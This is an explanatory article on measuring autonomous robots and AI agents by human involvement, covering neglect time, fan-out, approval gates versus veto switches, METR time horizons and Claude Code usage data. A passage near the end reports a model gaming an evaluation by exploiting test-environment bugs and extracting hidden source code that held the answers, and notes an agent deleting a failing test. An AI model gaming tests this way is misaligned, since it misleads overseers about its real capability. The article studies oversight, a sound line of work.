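# Measuring autonomous agents by human involvement: neglect tolerance and team productivity

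## What counts as human involvement, and why measure it?

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal. The term covers search-and-rescue robots, self-driving cars and, more recently, AI agents, which are language models that can use tools to run code, edit files or send messages. Few of these agents work entirely alone. Somebody sets the task, and usually somebody also answers questions, monitors progress and checks the result. Since the early 2000s, engineers have scored agents by how little of this help they need. Other researchers score what the person and the agent accomplish together. The two approaches can rank the same agents differently, depending partly on what the person does.

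### One software fault

Human involvement means any time or action that people put into an agent's work. Suppose an online shop charges some customers tax twice, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. Her involvement starts with the instruction, which could be one line about the symptom or a page that names the suspect file, the test to run and the code to leave alone. The page takes ten minutes to write but may save her thirty later.

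The agent reads the code, finds two tax rules that both look deliberate, and asks her which one should apply. Answering a *question* takes time too. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of the company's coding agent Claude Code, gives the common reasons why the agent stops. In 35% of cases it offered the user a choice between approaches, in 13% it sought to clarify a vague request, and in 12% it lacked a password or some other access. (Claude did the sorting, so the percentages are rough.)

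Next the agent tries to run a command that changes the customer database, and it halts until she clicks yes. This is an *approval*, and Claude Code's default settings require one for each action. Between approvals she may watch the log, and this *monitoring* uses her time even if she never touches the keyboard. Monitoring also depends on what she is shown. *From Watching to Steering* (2026), which studies how people supervise coding agents, recommends showing them the agent's observable actions instead of its own narrative.

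Then she notices that the agent has started rewriting the shipping module, and she tells it to stop. This is a *correction*, and it is also an intervention because it changes what the agent is doing while it works. Most corrections come later. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns, a turn being one stretch of agent work between two human messages. They pushed back after the agent had finished in about 46% of turns.

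When an agent reports success but one test still fails, the developer might rewrite six lines herself. After this *repair*, she does the *final review*, in which she reads the whole change and accepts it. Both can happen after the agent has stopped, so a log of the agent's working time can leave them out. This work is substantial, since only 59% of the code that agents produced in the SWE-chat sessions survived into the users' saved versions, and most of the rest was code that users chose to leave out. Baumann and colleagues warn that their timings omit any coding the user did before and after a session.

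### Which part of it is oversight

People can help the agent do its task, for example by telling it which tax rule applies, or they can oversee it. Oversight is involvement meant to detect and stop wrong or unwanted actions, whether or not it speeds up the task. For example, reading the database command before approving it protects the customers' records. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish a task layer, where the AI system does the work with or without human help, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work and step in to reduce risk. They judge oversight by how much it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, not by speed.

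It is harder to say whether a given click counts as oversight. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish gates, such as required approvals, where nothing happens until a human acts, from switches, such as vetoes and interruptions, where the process runs by default and a human can stop it. They argue that a gate can be a weaker safeguard than a switch, because a person who must click "approve" every time, and does so without judgement, oversees nothing. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools on his weblog, likewise complained in August 2026 that asking people to click OK every few steps while a coding agent works tires them and does not make the agent safe.

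Baum and Laux consider someone an overseer if they have the preparation and the position to follow what the system does and to intervene if necessary. A developer who watches closely, sees nothing wrong and never steps in can therefore be an overseer, but one who approves forty commands without reading them is not. A count of human actions doesn't measure oversight in this sense, because it would be forty for the developer who approved the commands unread and zero for both the one who watched closely and one who was away.

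In a small job, one person usually both contributes to the work and oversees it. For example, the developer who supplies the tax rule also protects the database. Baum and Laux warn that people who take part in a process can lose the critical distance they need to oversee it. They suggest that when nobody else is available during the job, a separate person review patterns across many jobs.

### Three things called autonomy

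"Autonomy" can mean what an agent can do unaided, what it is allowed to do unaided, or what it does unaided in actual use. Researchers have never settled on one meaning. *Autonomy Reconsidered*, by Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, surveys some thirty years of definitions and finds that some researchers define autonomy by a robot's capability, others define it by the robot's relationship with people, and many mix the two.

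Tests of ability remove the human and measure how far the agent gets. The research organisation METR, for instance, estimates an AI model's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that the model completes at a stated success rate. Success without help means little until one knows how hard the task was, as an example from Goodrich and colleagues shows. They consider every course of events that a robot's program can produce and calculate the share in which the robot reaches its goal. A thermostat that can do almost nothing but keep a room cool scores a perfect 1 without any human help, given a strong enough air conditioner and enough time.

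People choose what an agent is permitted to do. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. They describe five levels, each named after the user's role. To show that the levels do not depend on the agent's ability, they keep the model, tools and computer fixed and show how an agent at each level would handle a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

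| Level | User's role | Who does what with the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and runs the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises a report when the user asks. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over any part at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the research, and asks the user for preferences and expertise. The user can pause it and request changes but cannot take over. |
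| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password, gets stuck, or wants a yes to a consequential step. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. |

Even a very capable agent can be at level 1 if it has to wait for its user, and a simple enough job can put a crude agent at level 5. Feng and colleagues do not treat a higher level as better. They recommend level 1 for high-stakes expert work and level 4 for long runs of minor decisions, though they worry that users at level 4 will stop reading what they approve. They see a case for level 5 mainly in closed environments, or where users can be shown to make the result worse.

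*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the Feng levels, traces scales like this back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for the remote control of undersea equipment. The role names in the Feng levels describe the user, but *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, includes another scale on which the "consultant" or "collaborator" is the AI.

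Ability and permission are hard to keep apart, even for Feng and colleagues. They propose finding an agent's level by running it on a benchmark without a user and classing it as level 5 if it passes. But developers may require an agent that can pass alone to ask before every step. Their own definition would place that agent much lower, so the proposed test seems to measure ability rather than permission.

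How long an agent runs in practice depends on its ability, its permissions and its user's habits. In Anthropic's data, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one turn in a thousand ran beyond roughly 42 minutes. At the time, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours at 50% success. Anthropic interprets the gap as a sign that users give the models less latitude than the models could handle. It concedes that the comparison is loose, because METR's figure measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the model runs.

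People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions; by 750 sessions, the figure is above 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Whether human involvement appears to fall or rise with experience therefore depends on whether one counts approvals or interruptions. Anthropic attributes the pattern to experienced users watching the agent instead of approving each step, though it allows that they may simply attempt harder tasks.

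### Why count human minutes at all

Human attention is scarce. A developer who spends forty minutes steering an agent and checking its fix, when she could have written the fix in thirty, has lost ten minutes, however capable the agent is. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) bases a set of metrics on the "leverage" of attention. If a person can safely ignore a robot for a while, that person can do another task or run another robot.

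Final results do not show how much human involvement an agent needed. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-Together* that two agents can earn the same final score when one worked from a rough request and the other needed a detailed specification and repeated reminders. Their benchmark rebuilds coding tasks from real sessions.

So the developer's minutes are worth counting, but a single total is hard to interpret because the minutes serve different purposes. When she tells the agent for the second time to leave the shipping module alone, she is making up for a weak agent, and a better one would save her the minute. When she mentions that the finance department changed the tax rule last week, she is adding knowledge that the agent could not have found in the code. When she reads the database command before it runs, she is guarding against harm, and the check makes a difference only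 on the rare day when the command is wrong. If her total drops from ten minutes to five, the agent may have improved, or it may be applying last month's tax rule or running commands that nobody reads.

In practice, people intervene for several reasons. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes agents that rewrote six C programs in Rust with 29 human interventions. Ten of these clarified the task, seven clarified the workflow, and only six corrected an agent that had gone off track. The agents had raised 125 requests for help, but a software stand-in for the user settled 96 of them, so the count of 29 depends on the quality of the stand-in as well as the quality of the agents.

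A single category can also combine different kinds of involvement. Anthropic's most common reason for a human interruption, at 32%, is "to provide missing technical context or corrections", which covers both passing on the finance department's news and correcting the agent for wandering into the shipping module. Wu and colleagues separate the two. Their simulated user, a language model, can redirect the agent or bring up a new requirement, but their User Correction score counts only corrective steering and gives gentle nudges less weight.

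### Two families of measures

Low-involvement metrics are scores that improve when humans take part less, such as the time between interventions or the share of tasks that an agent finishes without human help. For self-driving cars, the usual example is the number of disengagements, when a test vehicle leaves autonomous mode. Two other metrics come from robotics. Neglect tolerance is how well a robot keeps up its performance while its operator ignores it, and fan-out is the number of robots that one person can run at once. The inventors of these metrics still wanted people involved. Olsen and Goodrich wanted robots that do what people want, when people want it, and they began their paper by calling robots that work with no human intervention an "interesting but ultimately marginal goal".

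Measures of team productivity divide the accepted output of humans and agents together by the resources used, above all human time, including review and repair. If the developer spends one minute on a question and saves half an hour of repair, her team's productivity rises even though fewer tasks are completed without human involvement. These measures can also show when a person and an agent do better together than either would alone. Gaube and colleagues call this synergy and consider it the most demanding form of effective oversight.

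Olsen and Goodrich agreed that results matter most, but they wanted other metrics because a designer cannot tell from results alone what to fix. A team may be slow because its robot keeps getting stuck or because the controls take a long time to operate, and the output looks the same either way.

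## How are neglect tolerance and fan-out measured?

Researchers measure neglect time, which mostly reflects the robot, and interaction time, which mostly reflects the controls, so that they can tell a weak robot from clumsy controls. They get both times by observing how the robot's performance changes when a person leaves it alone and then comes back. They then calculate fan-out from the two times with simple arithmetic, although people's behaviour makes both times hard to measure.

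### From a neglect curve to a number of robots

Olsen and Goodrich explain neglect with a very simple robot. The user gives it a compass direction, and it travels that way until it meets a tree or a rock, where it stops and waits. Its performance is the speed at which it approaches a target. On any one leg, performance stays at full speed until the robot meets an obstacle, then drops to zero. The distance to the next obstacle varies, so the average over many legs declines gradually with the time since the user last paid attention. The graph of this average is the neglect curve. It falls sooner if the trees are closer together, but enlarging the forest without changing the spacing has no effect.

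To get a single number from the curve, researchers choose a threshold, the lowest performance they will accept. Neglect time (NT) is how long performance takes to fall to that threshold. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to get the robot working well again. The person has to pick the robot that needs attention, find out where it is and what has gone wrong, decide what it should do, and turn that decision into commands. Olsen and Goodrich believe most of this work is thinking, and no instrument can detect whether a user is thinking about the robot or daydreaming. Their 2003 paper therefore uses "interaction effort", a unitless quantity useful only for comparing one interface with another. Later work generally uses interaction time, in seconds.

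Suppose that a robot has a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 20 seconds.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot attention demand (RAD) | IT / (IT + NT) | 20 / 80 = 0.25 |
| Free time | 1 − RAD | 0.75 |
| Fan-out | 1 / RAD, which equals NT / IT + 1 | 60 / 20 + 1 = 4 |

While this robot runs alone for 60 seconds, the person can attend to three others for 20 seconds each and return just as the robot reaches the threshold, so she can run four robots in all. In a mixed team, each robot's neglect time must be long enough to cover the interactions with all the others.

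Halving the interaction time to 10 seconds or doubling the neglect time to 120 seconds would raise fan-out to seven. But a change that improves one time can make the other worse. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts instructions in formal logic and reasons for itself. If it ran alone for 120 seconds but each instruction took 60 seconds to compose, fan-out would drop to three. Neglect time is also a poor target by itself, since a robot can increase it by driving more slowly.

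### Getting the two times from real people

Olsen and Goodrich suggested measuring neglect time without a user, by putting the robot in a random place, giving it a random goal and timing it until it stops making progress. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, tried this and got times much longer than those in actual use. Their videotapes showed users redirecting robots that were about to enter a dead end. Users also distrusted the robots' handling of small obstacles and gave them short, safe goals.

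Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time (AT), which runs from a command until the robot either stops making progress or receives another command. They estimated fan-out as AT / IT, which differs from NT / IT + 1 by at most one robot. A car keeps moving while its driver steers, so its activity time is NT + IT and its fan-out is NT / IT + 1. A factory robot stands still while someone sets it up, so its activity time is NT and its fan-out is NT / IT.

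Researchers can also measure fan-out directly by adding robots until the team's results stop improving. Because this takes many trials at every team size, Olsen and Wood instead gave people more robots than they could handle and counted, at regular intervals, how many were active. The count can be too low for reasons unrelated to the robots. In early trials all the robots started in one corner and got in each other's way, so Olsen and Wood spread them around the edge of the maze. Some of the paid students also didn't try very hard. When Olsen and Wood held races with cash prizes instead, the measured fan-out was much higher.

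In the first race, eight people searched simulated mazes with 18 robots available to each. There were three types of robot, all with the same controls. People kept an average of 1.46 robots active when the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.94 when they could bounce off obstacles, and 5.11 when they could plan a path around what was nearby. Dividing activity time by fan-out gave almost the same interaction effort for all three types (3.06, 2.77 and 2.88). Olsen and Wood took this as support for their equation, since the controls had not changed.

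That support is weaker than it looks. The average number of active robots has to equal the rate at which the person gives commands multiplied by the average activity time, so activity time divided by fan-out is just the average gap between commands. The race therefore showed that people gave commands at much the same pace whichever robots they had, but not how long they spent thinking about each one. Activity time divided by fan-out does respond to a worse interface, rising by 25% to 46%, depending on the robot, when the maze no longer fitted on the screen and people had to scroll.

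Another method measures the user's free time. Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving the user a second job, such as counting birds while she guides the robot. If she counts more birds and the robot arrives no later, the robot is taking less of her attention. *Plan or not* (2014) describes a search-and-rescue experiment in which people solved puzzles while working with a remote robot. It reports a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not, corresponding to attention demands of about 0.43 and 0.60.

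Researchers still use these estimates to choose team sizes. *FleetScape* (2026) timed pilots in trial runs for its study of drone control and found that they needed about 5 seconds to send off a recharged drone, 38 seconds to take manual control and 51 seconds to replan a route. Each drone needed one of these interactions roughly every 263 seconds, and about half of the interactions were take-offs. These figures imply that one pilot could run nine to twelve drones.

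### One robot under three control schemes

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, measured whole curves instead of single times. They recruited 40 computer science and engineering undergraduates who had never driven the robots, and had them guide a simulated robot through mazes to a goal. Each student used two of three control schemes:

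- *Teleoperation:* the student steered with a joystick while the robot avoided obstacles.
- *Point-to-point:* the student told the robot what to do at the next junction, such as turn left.
- *Scripted:* the student laid out a series of points, and the robot tried to visit them in order.

The experiment needed a score for every moment, not just for the finished task. Crandall and colleagues divided the robot's progress by the most progress it could have made:

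performance = reduction in the remaining distance to the goal / (top speed × time elapsed)

The robot's top speed was 30 inches per second. A robot that got 15 inches closer to the goal in one second therefore scored 0.5, and one that moved away from the goal scored below zero. The distance to the goal was the length of the shortest route through the maze, so driving towards the goal into a dead end did not raise the score.

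To measure the effect of neglect, the researchers made people neglect the robot for known lengths of time. A student could work with the robot for as long as he liked, but when he clicked to leave it, the software locked him out for a random 10 to 60 seconds if the robot was scripted, a random 5 to 30 seconds if it was point-to-point, and always 10 seconds if it was teleoperated. Meanwhile, he drove a second robot or, if both robots were locked, did two-digit sums. The 120 ten-minute sessions produced one curve for performance during neglect and another for recovery after the student returned.

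In mazes of moderate complexity, the scripted robot still ran at about 40% of capacity after 30 seconds alone, while the teleoperated and point-to-point robots were at or near zero. Performance recovered fastest under teleoperation, as one would expect with direct joystick control. Point-to-point control eventually reached about the same peak as teleoperation, but the scripted robot appeared to peak lower. Crandall and colleagues warn that this lower peak is somewhat misleading, because the graph is drawn as if people left each robot when it was performing best, which they did not do with the scripted robot. To keep average performance at about 0.30, a student had to give a teleoperated robot almost constant attention, and a point-to-point robot needed much more attention than a scripted one.

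The scripted robot's advantage shrank outside the simulator. Eight college students, all with some experience of driving the robot, guided a real one through a condemned building where the researchers had placed boxes. The video game Tetris served as the distraction. Point-to-point control now gave higher performance while people attended to the robot, but performance then decayed faster when they looked away. Crandall and colleagues attribute the change largely to the real robot's uncertainty about its own position, which sometimes made it misplace the points people had marked on the map. The study had only eight users, but the result suggests that a neglect time measured in one setting may not hold in another. Crandall and colleagues also advise measuring people with the same skills as those who will use the system.

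Some researchers define neglect tolerance as the pair of neglect time and interaction time, whereas Olsen and Goodrich use the term for neglect time alone. Calculating fan-out requires both times, so a paper that reports only how long a robot can run unattended must also report interaction time.

### Why the threshold decides the answer

Someone has to choose a threshold before a neglect time can be read from either curve. Suppose a robot works at 90% of capacity when its operator leaves and then loses one percentage point per second, and that she can bring it back to 90% at a steady rate in 20 seconds, however far it has fallen.

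| Threshold | Neglect time | RAD | Fan-out | Average performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 s | 0.40 | 2.5 | 75% |
| 30% | 60 s | 0.25 | 4 | 60% |
| 10% | 80 s | 0.20 | 5 | 50% |

All three rows use the same robot, controls and person. Fan-out doubles between the top row and the bottom because the researcher accepts worse work. The threshold can also change which of two robots has the longer neglect time, because some robots' curves fall more steeply than others.

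Lowering the threshold doesn't necessarily increase the team's total work either. Four robots at 60% do as much as 2.4 robots at full capacity, and five at 50% do as much as 2.5. But Crandall and colleagues point out that a lower threshold may also lengthen interaction time, since the person has to revive a robot in a worse state. If reviving a robot from 10% took 25 seconds instead of 20, fan-out would rise only from 4 to 4.2, and the total would fall from 2.4 to 2.1.

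Crandall and colleagues address this by trying many thresholds and plotting average performance against RAD for each control scheme. If one scheme gives better performance for less attention in every environment, the designer can discard the other. In the condemned building, scripted control took less attention but point-to-point control gave better performance, so the choice depended on what else the operator had to do. They chose thresholds by average performance, but mention that a designer might instead require 90% confidence that the robot won't fail. That seems the better criterion for a robot that can do damage, because its average performance can be good even if it occasionally fails badly.

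### Predicting a team from a single robot

If the curves describe a robot well enough, a designer should be able to predict a team's performance without building the team. Crandall and colleagues tested this with simulated robots that explored a maze and looked for goals. They used data from thirteen people to produce the curves for two control schemes, point-to-point and "region of interest", in which the robot planned its own route through an area. They then predicted the performance of every three-robot team: all point-to-point, all region-of-interest, and the two mixtures. For each team, they chose the thresholds that gave the highest total performance while leaving the person enough time for all three robots.

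A separate group of 24 people then ran those teams in mazes of three levels of complexity, and each session ended when the team collected nine goals. The predictions were close in the simpler mazes, and the teams finished in almost the order the model had predicted. These predictions would have worked well for a designer who wanted only to choose the best team.

In complex mazes, teams with two or three point-to-point robots finished much sooner than predicted because of how people used them. The model adds up the performance of independent robots, but in this game any robot could collect any goal. Under heavy workload, people stationed the robots in different parts of the maze, a "zone defense", and ignored each one until a goal appeared nearby. An idle robot's performance is below any threshold, yet leaving it idle was a good decision. The model had also predicted that two robots would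 do as well as three in these cases, so it at least identified the teams that would overload their operators.

### Robots that have to wait

The basic formula leaves no slack. Four robots that each need 25% of a person's time take up all of it, so if one interaction lasts 30 seconds instead of 20, the other three each wait ten seconds longer. Even when the average load is low, two robots may need help at the same moment. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), which describes a way of training robots with occasional human help, extrapolates from single-robot sessions to estimate that ten robots would keep one operator busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It cautions that such averages don't establish a maximum for simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

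*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) compared the formula's predictions with what people achieved. Twelve people each ran teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. They had eight minutes to carry objects out of a maze before it "blew up" with everything in it. To pick up an object, the person also had to find a city on a map, which stood in for identifying something on video. The score was the number of objects collected minus robots lost.

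Teams of six and eight robots collected only about three more objects than teams of two, though they fetched more of the distant ones. They also lost more robots than teams of two or four. Crandall and Cummings concluded that the best team size was between four and six, depending on how much a robot was worth compared with an object. They then asked whether four published methods could have predicted this from measurements at a single team size.

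| Method | Predicted fan-out (observed: four to six) |
|---|---|
| Average number of active robots | Rises with the size of the measured team; about four from teams of eight |
| NT / IT + 1 | Rises with the size of the measured team; within the observed range only from teams of six or eight |
| NT / (IT + WT) + 1, where WT is waiting time | Fairly consistent, but too low |
| The performance curves of Crandall and colleagues | Three from teams of two, four or eight; five from teams of six |

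The basic formula failed because neglect time wasn't a fixed property of the robot. Interaction time changed by little more than two seconds between the smallest teams and the largest, but neglect time rose sharply. People with two robots had time to micromanage and changed a robot's route whenever it seemed to behave oddly, while people with eight let the robots finish their routes. Part of the rise was due to the longer trips that robots made in big teams. But because of the micromanaging, a designer who measured neglect time with a small team would have underestimated how many robots one operator could run.

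Adding waiting time to the formula, as Cummings and Mitchell had proposed earlier, made the predictions steadier. In the example with NT of 60 seconds and IT of 20, an average wait of 10 seconds lowers fan-out from four to three. A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. People with larger teams chose the robot that most needed help less often, though Crandall and Cummings could only estimate the best choice by simulation. Interaction time doesn't account for this difficulty in dividing attention well.

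False alarms also take up attention, but the standard fan-out model leaves them out. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) therefore revised the metric for soccer-playing humanoid robots in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*.

### Robots that depend on each other

All of these formulas apply to robots that do separate jobs. If two robots carry the same beam, the operator must also coordinate their movements, and this coordination demand adds to the time she gives each robot. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* describes a classification by Lewis, who studies human control of robot teams. Fan-out fits the class in which the operator's work grows in proportion to the number of robots. The work grows faster than that when the operator has to manage close coordination between robots.

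Coordination between robots can quickly reduce the number an operator can manage. Suppose the robots from the first example, which need 20 seconds each in an 80-second cycle, also need 5 seconds of coordination per pair. Three robots have three pairs and take 75 seconds, which fits within the cycle. Four robots have six pairs and take 110 seconds, and eight would take 300. The operator can therefore manage only three robots, although the formula gives a fan-out of four.

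An operator can manage more robots if the robots can coordinate themselves. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes a system for commanding robot swarms, notes that sending one command to several robots reduces the interaction time per robot. A person who can run four robots individually could then run four groups of four, provided that a group needs no more attention than a single robot.

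That is a large proviso, and results in practice have been modest. *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009) reports that people who directed search-and-rescue robots from point to point were at or beyond their limits with 12 robots. Some researchers prefer to ask how many people a given set of robots needs, which *Live Document*, an online survey of human-robot interaction, describes as an intermediate position. Under this approach, operators can hand robots over to one another. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (Whetten, Goodrich and Guo) suggests that operators who coordinate may have spare capacity that a single-operator measure misses.

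### What the operator believes

Olsen and Wood's users redirected robots that could have continued alone, and Crandall and Cummings's users did so more often when they had few robots. The measured times in both studies therefore reflected both the robot's ability and the person's expectations of it. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) model these separately, as the time a robot can work self-sufficiently and the time its human estimates it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, which they call potential fan-out. Actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the gap between the human's estimate and the robot's ability widens.

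Both kinds of mistake can reduce the number of robots an operator keeps working. Suppose again that a robot can run alone for 60 seconds and needs 20 seconds of attention. An operator who believes it can run alone for only 30 seconds will keep returning early, so she will have time for only two or three robots. An operator with four robots who believes each can run alone for 90 seconds will leave each one idle for 30 seconds of every 110-second cycle. On average, about 2.9 of her four robots will be working. Better batteries or navigation would not help the cautious operator unless she also learned to trust the robots to run alone for longer.

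Perkins and colleagues tested their model against the two most common fan-out models and found that, as they had predicted, both overestimated how many robots people kept working. Crandall and Cummings had not seen a consistent overestimate, possibly because they ended each neglect period when the operator came back, so their neglect times already reflected the operator's caution. Neglect times based only on the robot's ability would have been longer and led to higher fan-out estimates.

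To study the two quantities separately, researchers need to know what the operator believes. *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes a way to find out, using simulations modelled on escape rooms in which a player sends robots to collect keys and open locks before time runs out. In the simpler version, each time the player instructs a robot, she estimates how long it will work, and a countdown based on her estimate reminds her when to return. The software also calculates how long the robot could have continued if she had not come back. In the later version, this calculation is itself an estimate because other traffic can block the robots' paths.

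A follow-up study, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), tested the new model in a new domain with more uncertainty and again found it more accurate than two older ones. After correction for measurement error, only the new model's predictions were bounded. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, reports three experiments in all and extends the model to commands given to whole groups. He found that group commands let people run larger teams but made it harder to observe and direct individual agents.

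This evidence comes from one research group and its own simulations. The simpler escape room also hides the moving robots from the player, who sees only paths projected from her estimates. Hiding the robots lets the researchers measure interaction time cleanly, but it prevents the player from discovering a wrong estimate by watching the robots, as a real operator might. In both versions the software treats any activity as acceptable performance, so a robot that carries the wrong key to the wrong door still adds to the measured fan-out.

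## Which low-involvement measures are used for AI agents?

Researchers can watch a maze robot's performance decline while its operator is away, because the robot moves closer to its goal or farther from it every second. A coding agent's progress is rarely this easy to measure. An hour into a job, the agent may have rewritten half the files, and it is hard to tell whether it has nearly finished or gone badly wrong until somebody runs the tests. This makes neglect time difficult to measure, and most scores used for AI agents measure only one part of it. Some check whether the finished work is good enough, and others record how long or how often the agent works without a person.

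| Measure | What it records | Performance threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Success on test tasks with no human present | A stated success rate, usually 50% or 80% |
| Turn duration | Running time between human inputs | None |
| Approvals, interruptions, interventions | Human actions per turn or session | None |
| Automation level | Whether the human or the AI did most of the work | Loose: the AI must complete most of the task |
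| Share of tasks done untouched | Tasks that succeeded with no intervention | Success, if somebody checks it |
| Share of chats interrupted | Chats in which the agent had to stop for the user | None |

### Tests with no human present

The best-known test of what AI agents can do unaided is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the organisation updates with new results, explains the procedure. METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can. There are over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or an estimate where METR has no reliable times. An agent then tries each task six times, with tools and a time limit but no human help, and software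 scores the results. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to them, which has this form:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is four hours and k is 1. The agent should succeed in 50% of attempts at four-hour tasks, 80% at one-hour tasks and 20% at sixteen-hour tasks. Its time horizon is four hours at 50% success but one hour at 80%, so the choice of threshold matters, as it does for a robot.

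These percentages are averages over results that vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again after a failure would therefore often not help.

Neglect time and the time horizon both come from finding where a falling curve crosses a threshold, but METR's curve plots success against the time a person would need to do the task, not the time since a person last attended to the agent. Agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might take twenty minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours. METR says that the time horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. Anthropic's *When AI builds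 itself* describes METR as finding that Claude Mythos Preview could "work for" at least 16 hours, although METR had estimated how hard a task the model could do.

The test leaves out most of the human involvement in ordinary work. METR writes self-contained, precise tasks, so it has already done the work of a developer who spends ten minutes on instructions. Its human completion times are for people new to the project, and someone who knew the code would often be faster. Nobody reviews the result as a colleague would. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

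Measured time horizons have grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, gives about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and a doubling time of roughly seven months since 2019. By May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the models. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task set. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 critique by Naam, puts the same model's horizon at about four hours for 80% success.

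The figures were uncertain even before the models reached that limit. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that only 14 tasks covered the one-to-four-hour range that mattered most in 2025. Their topics were public, so a company could train its models for them, perhaps by accident. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that leaving out the public tasks usually makes little difference to the 50% horizon, though it cut Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%. Errors in the human completion times may matter more. METR roughly estimates that correcting them would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

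A success threshold also requires a decision about what counts as success. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

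| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, although the model and the tasks are the same. The middle row has a wide interval because leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also believes that a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats. A developer who checks only whether the tests pass would face the same problem if her agent deleted a failing test, because she would record the task as a success without human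 help.

METR now also uses other evidence. In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

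### Records of how people use agents

Usage statistics come from real work with people present, but they have no performance threshold. Turn duration, which Anthropic reported in its February 2026 study of Claude Code, is the closest of them to neglect time. It measures the time from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. A 45-second turn therefore counts the same whether the agent stopped because it had fixed the bug or because it lacked a password.

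Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile turn duration rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median hardly changed. Anthropic considers the longest turns more revealing than the median because they reflect the most ambitious uses. One would expect a stable median when many inexperienced users are joining.

The longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases, which suggests to Anthropic that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it bigger jobs. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suspects this was because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

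A faster agent can also look less autonomous because its turns are shorter. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. A 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating output would take 18 minutes in fast mode.

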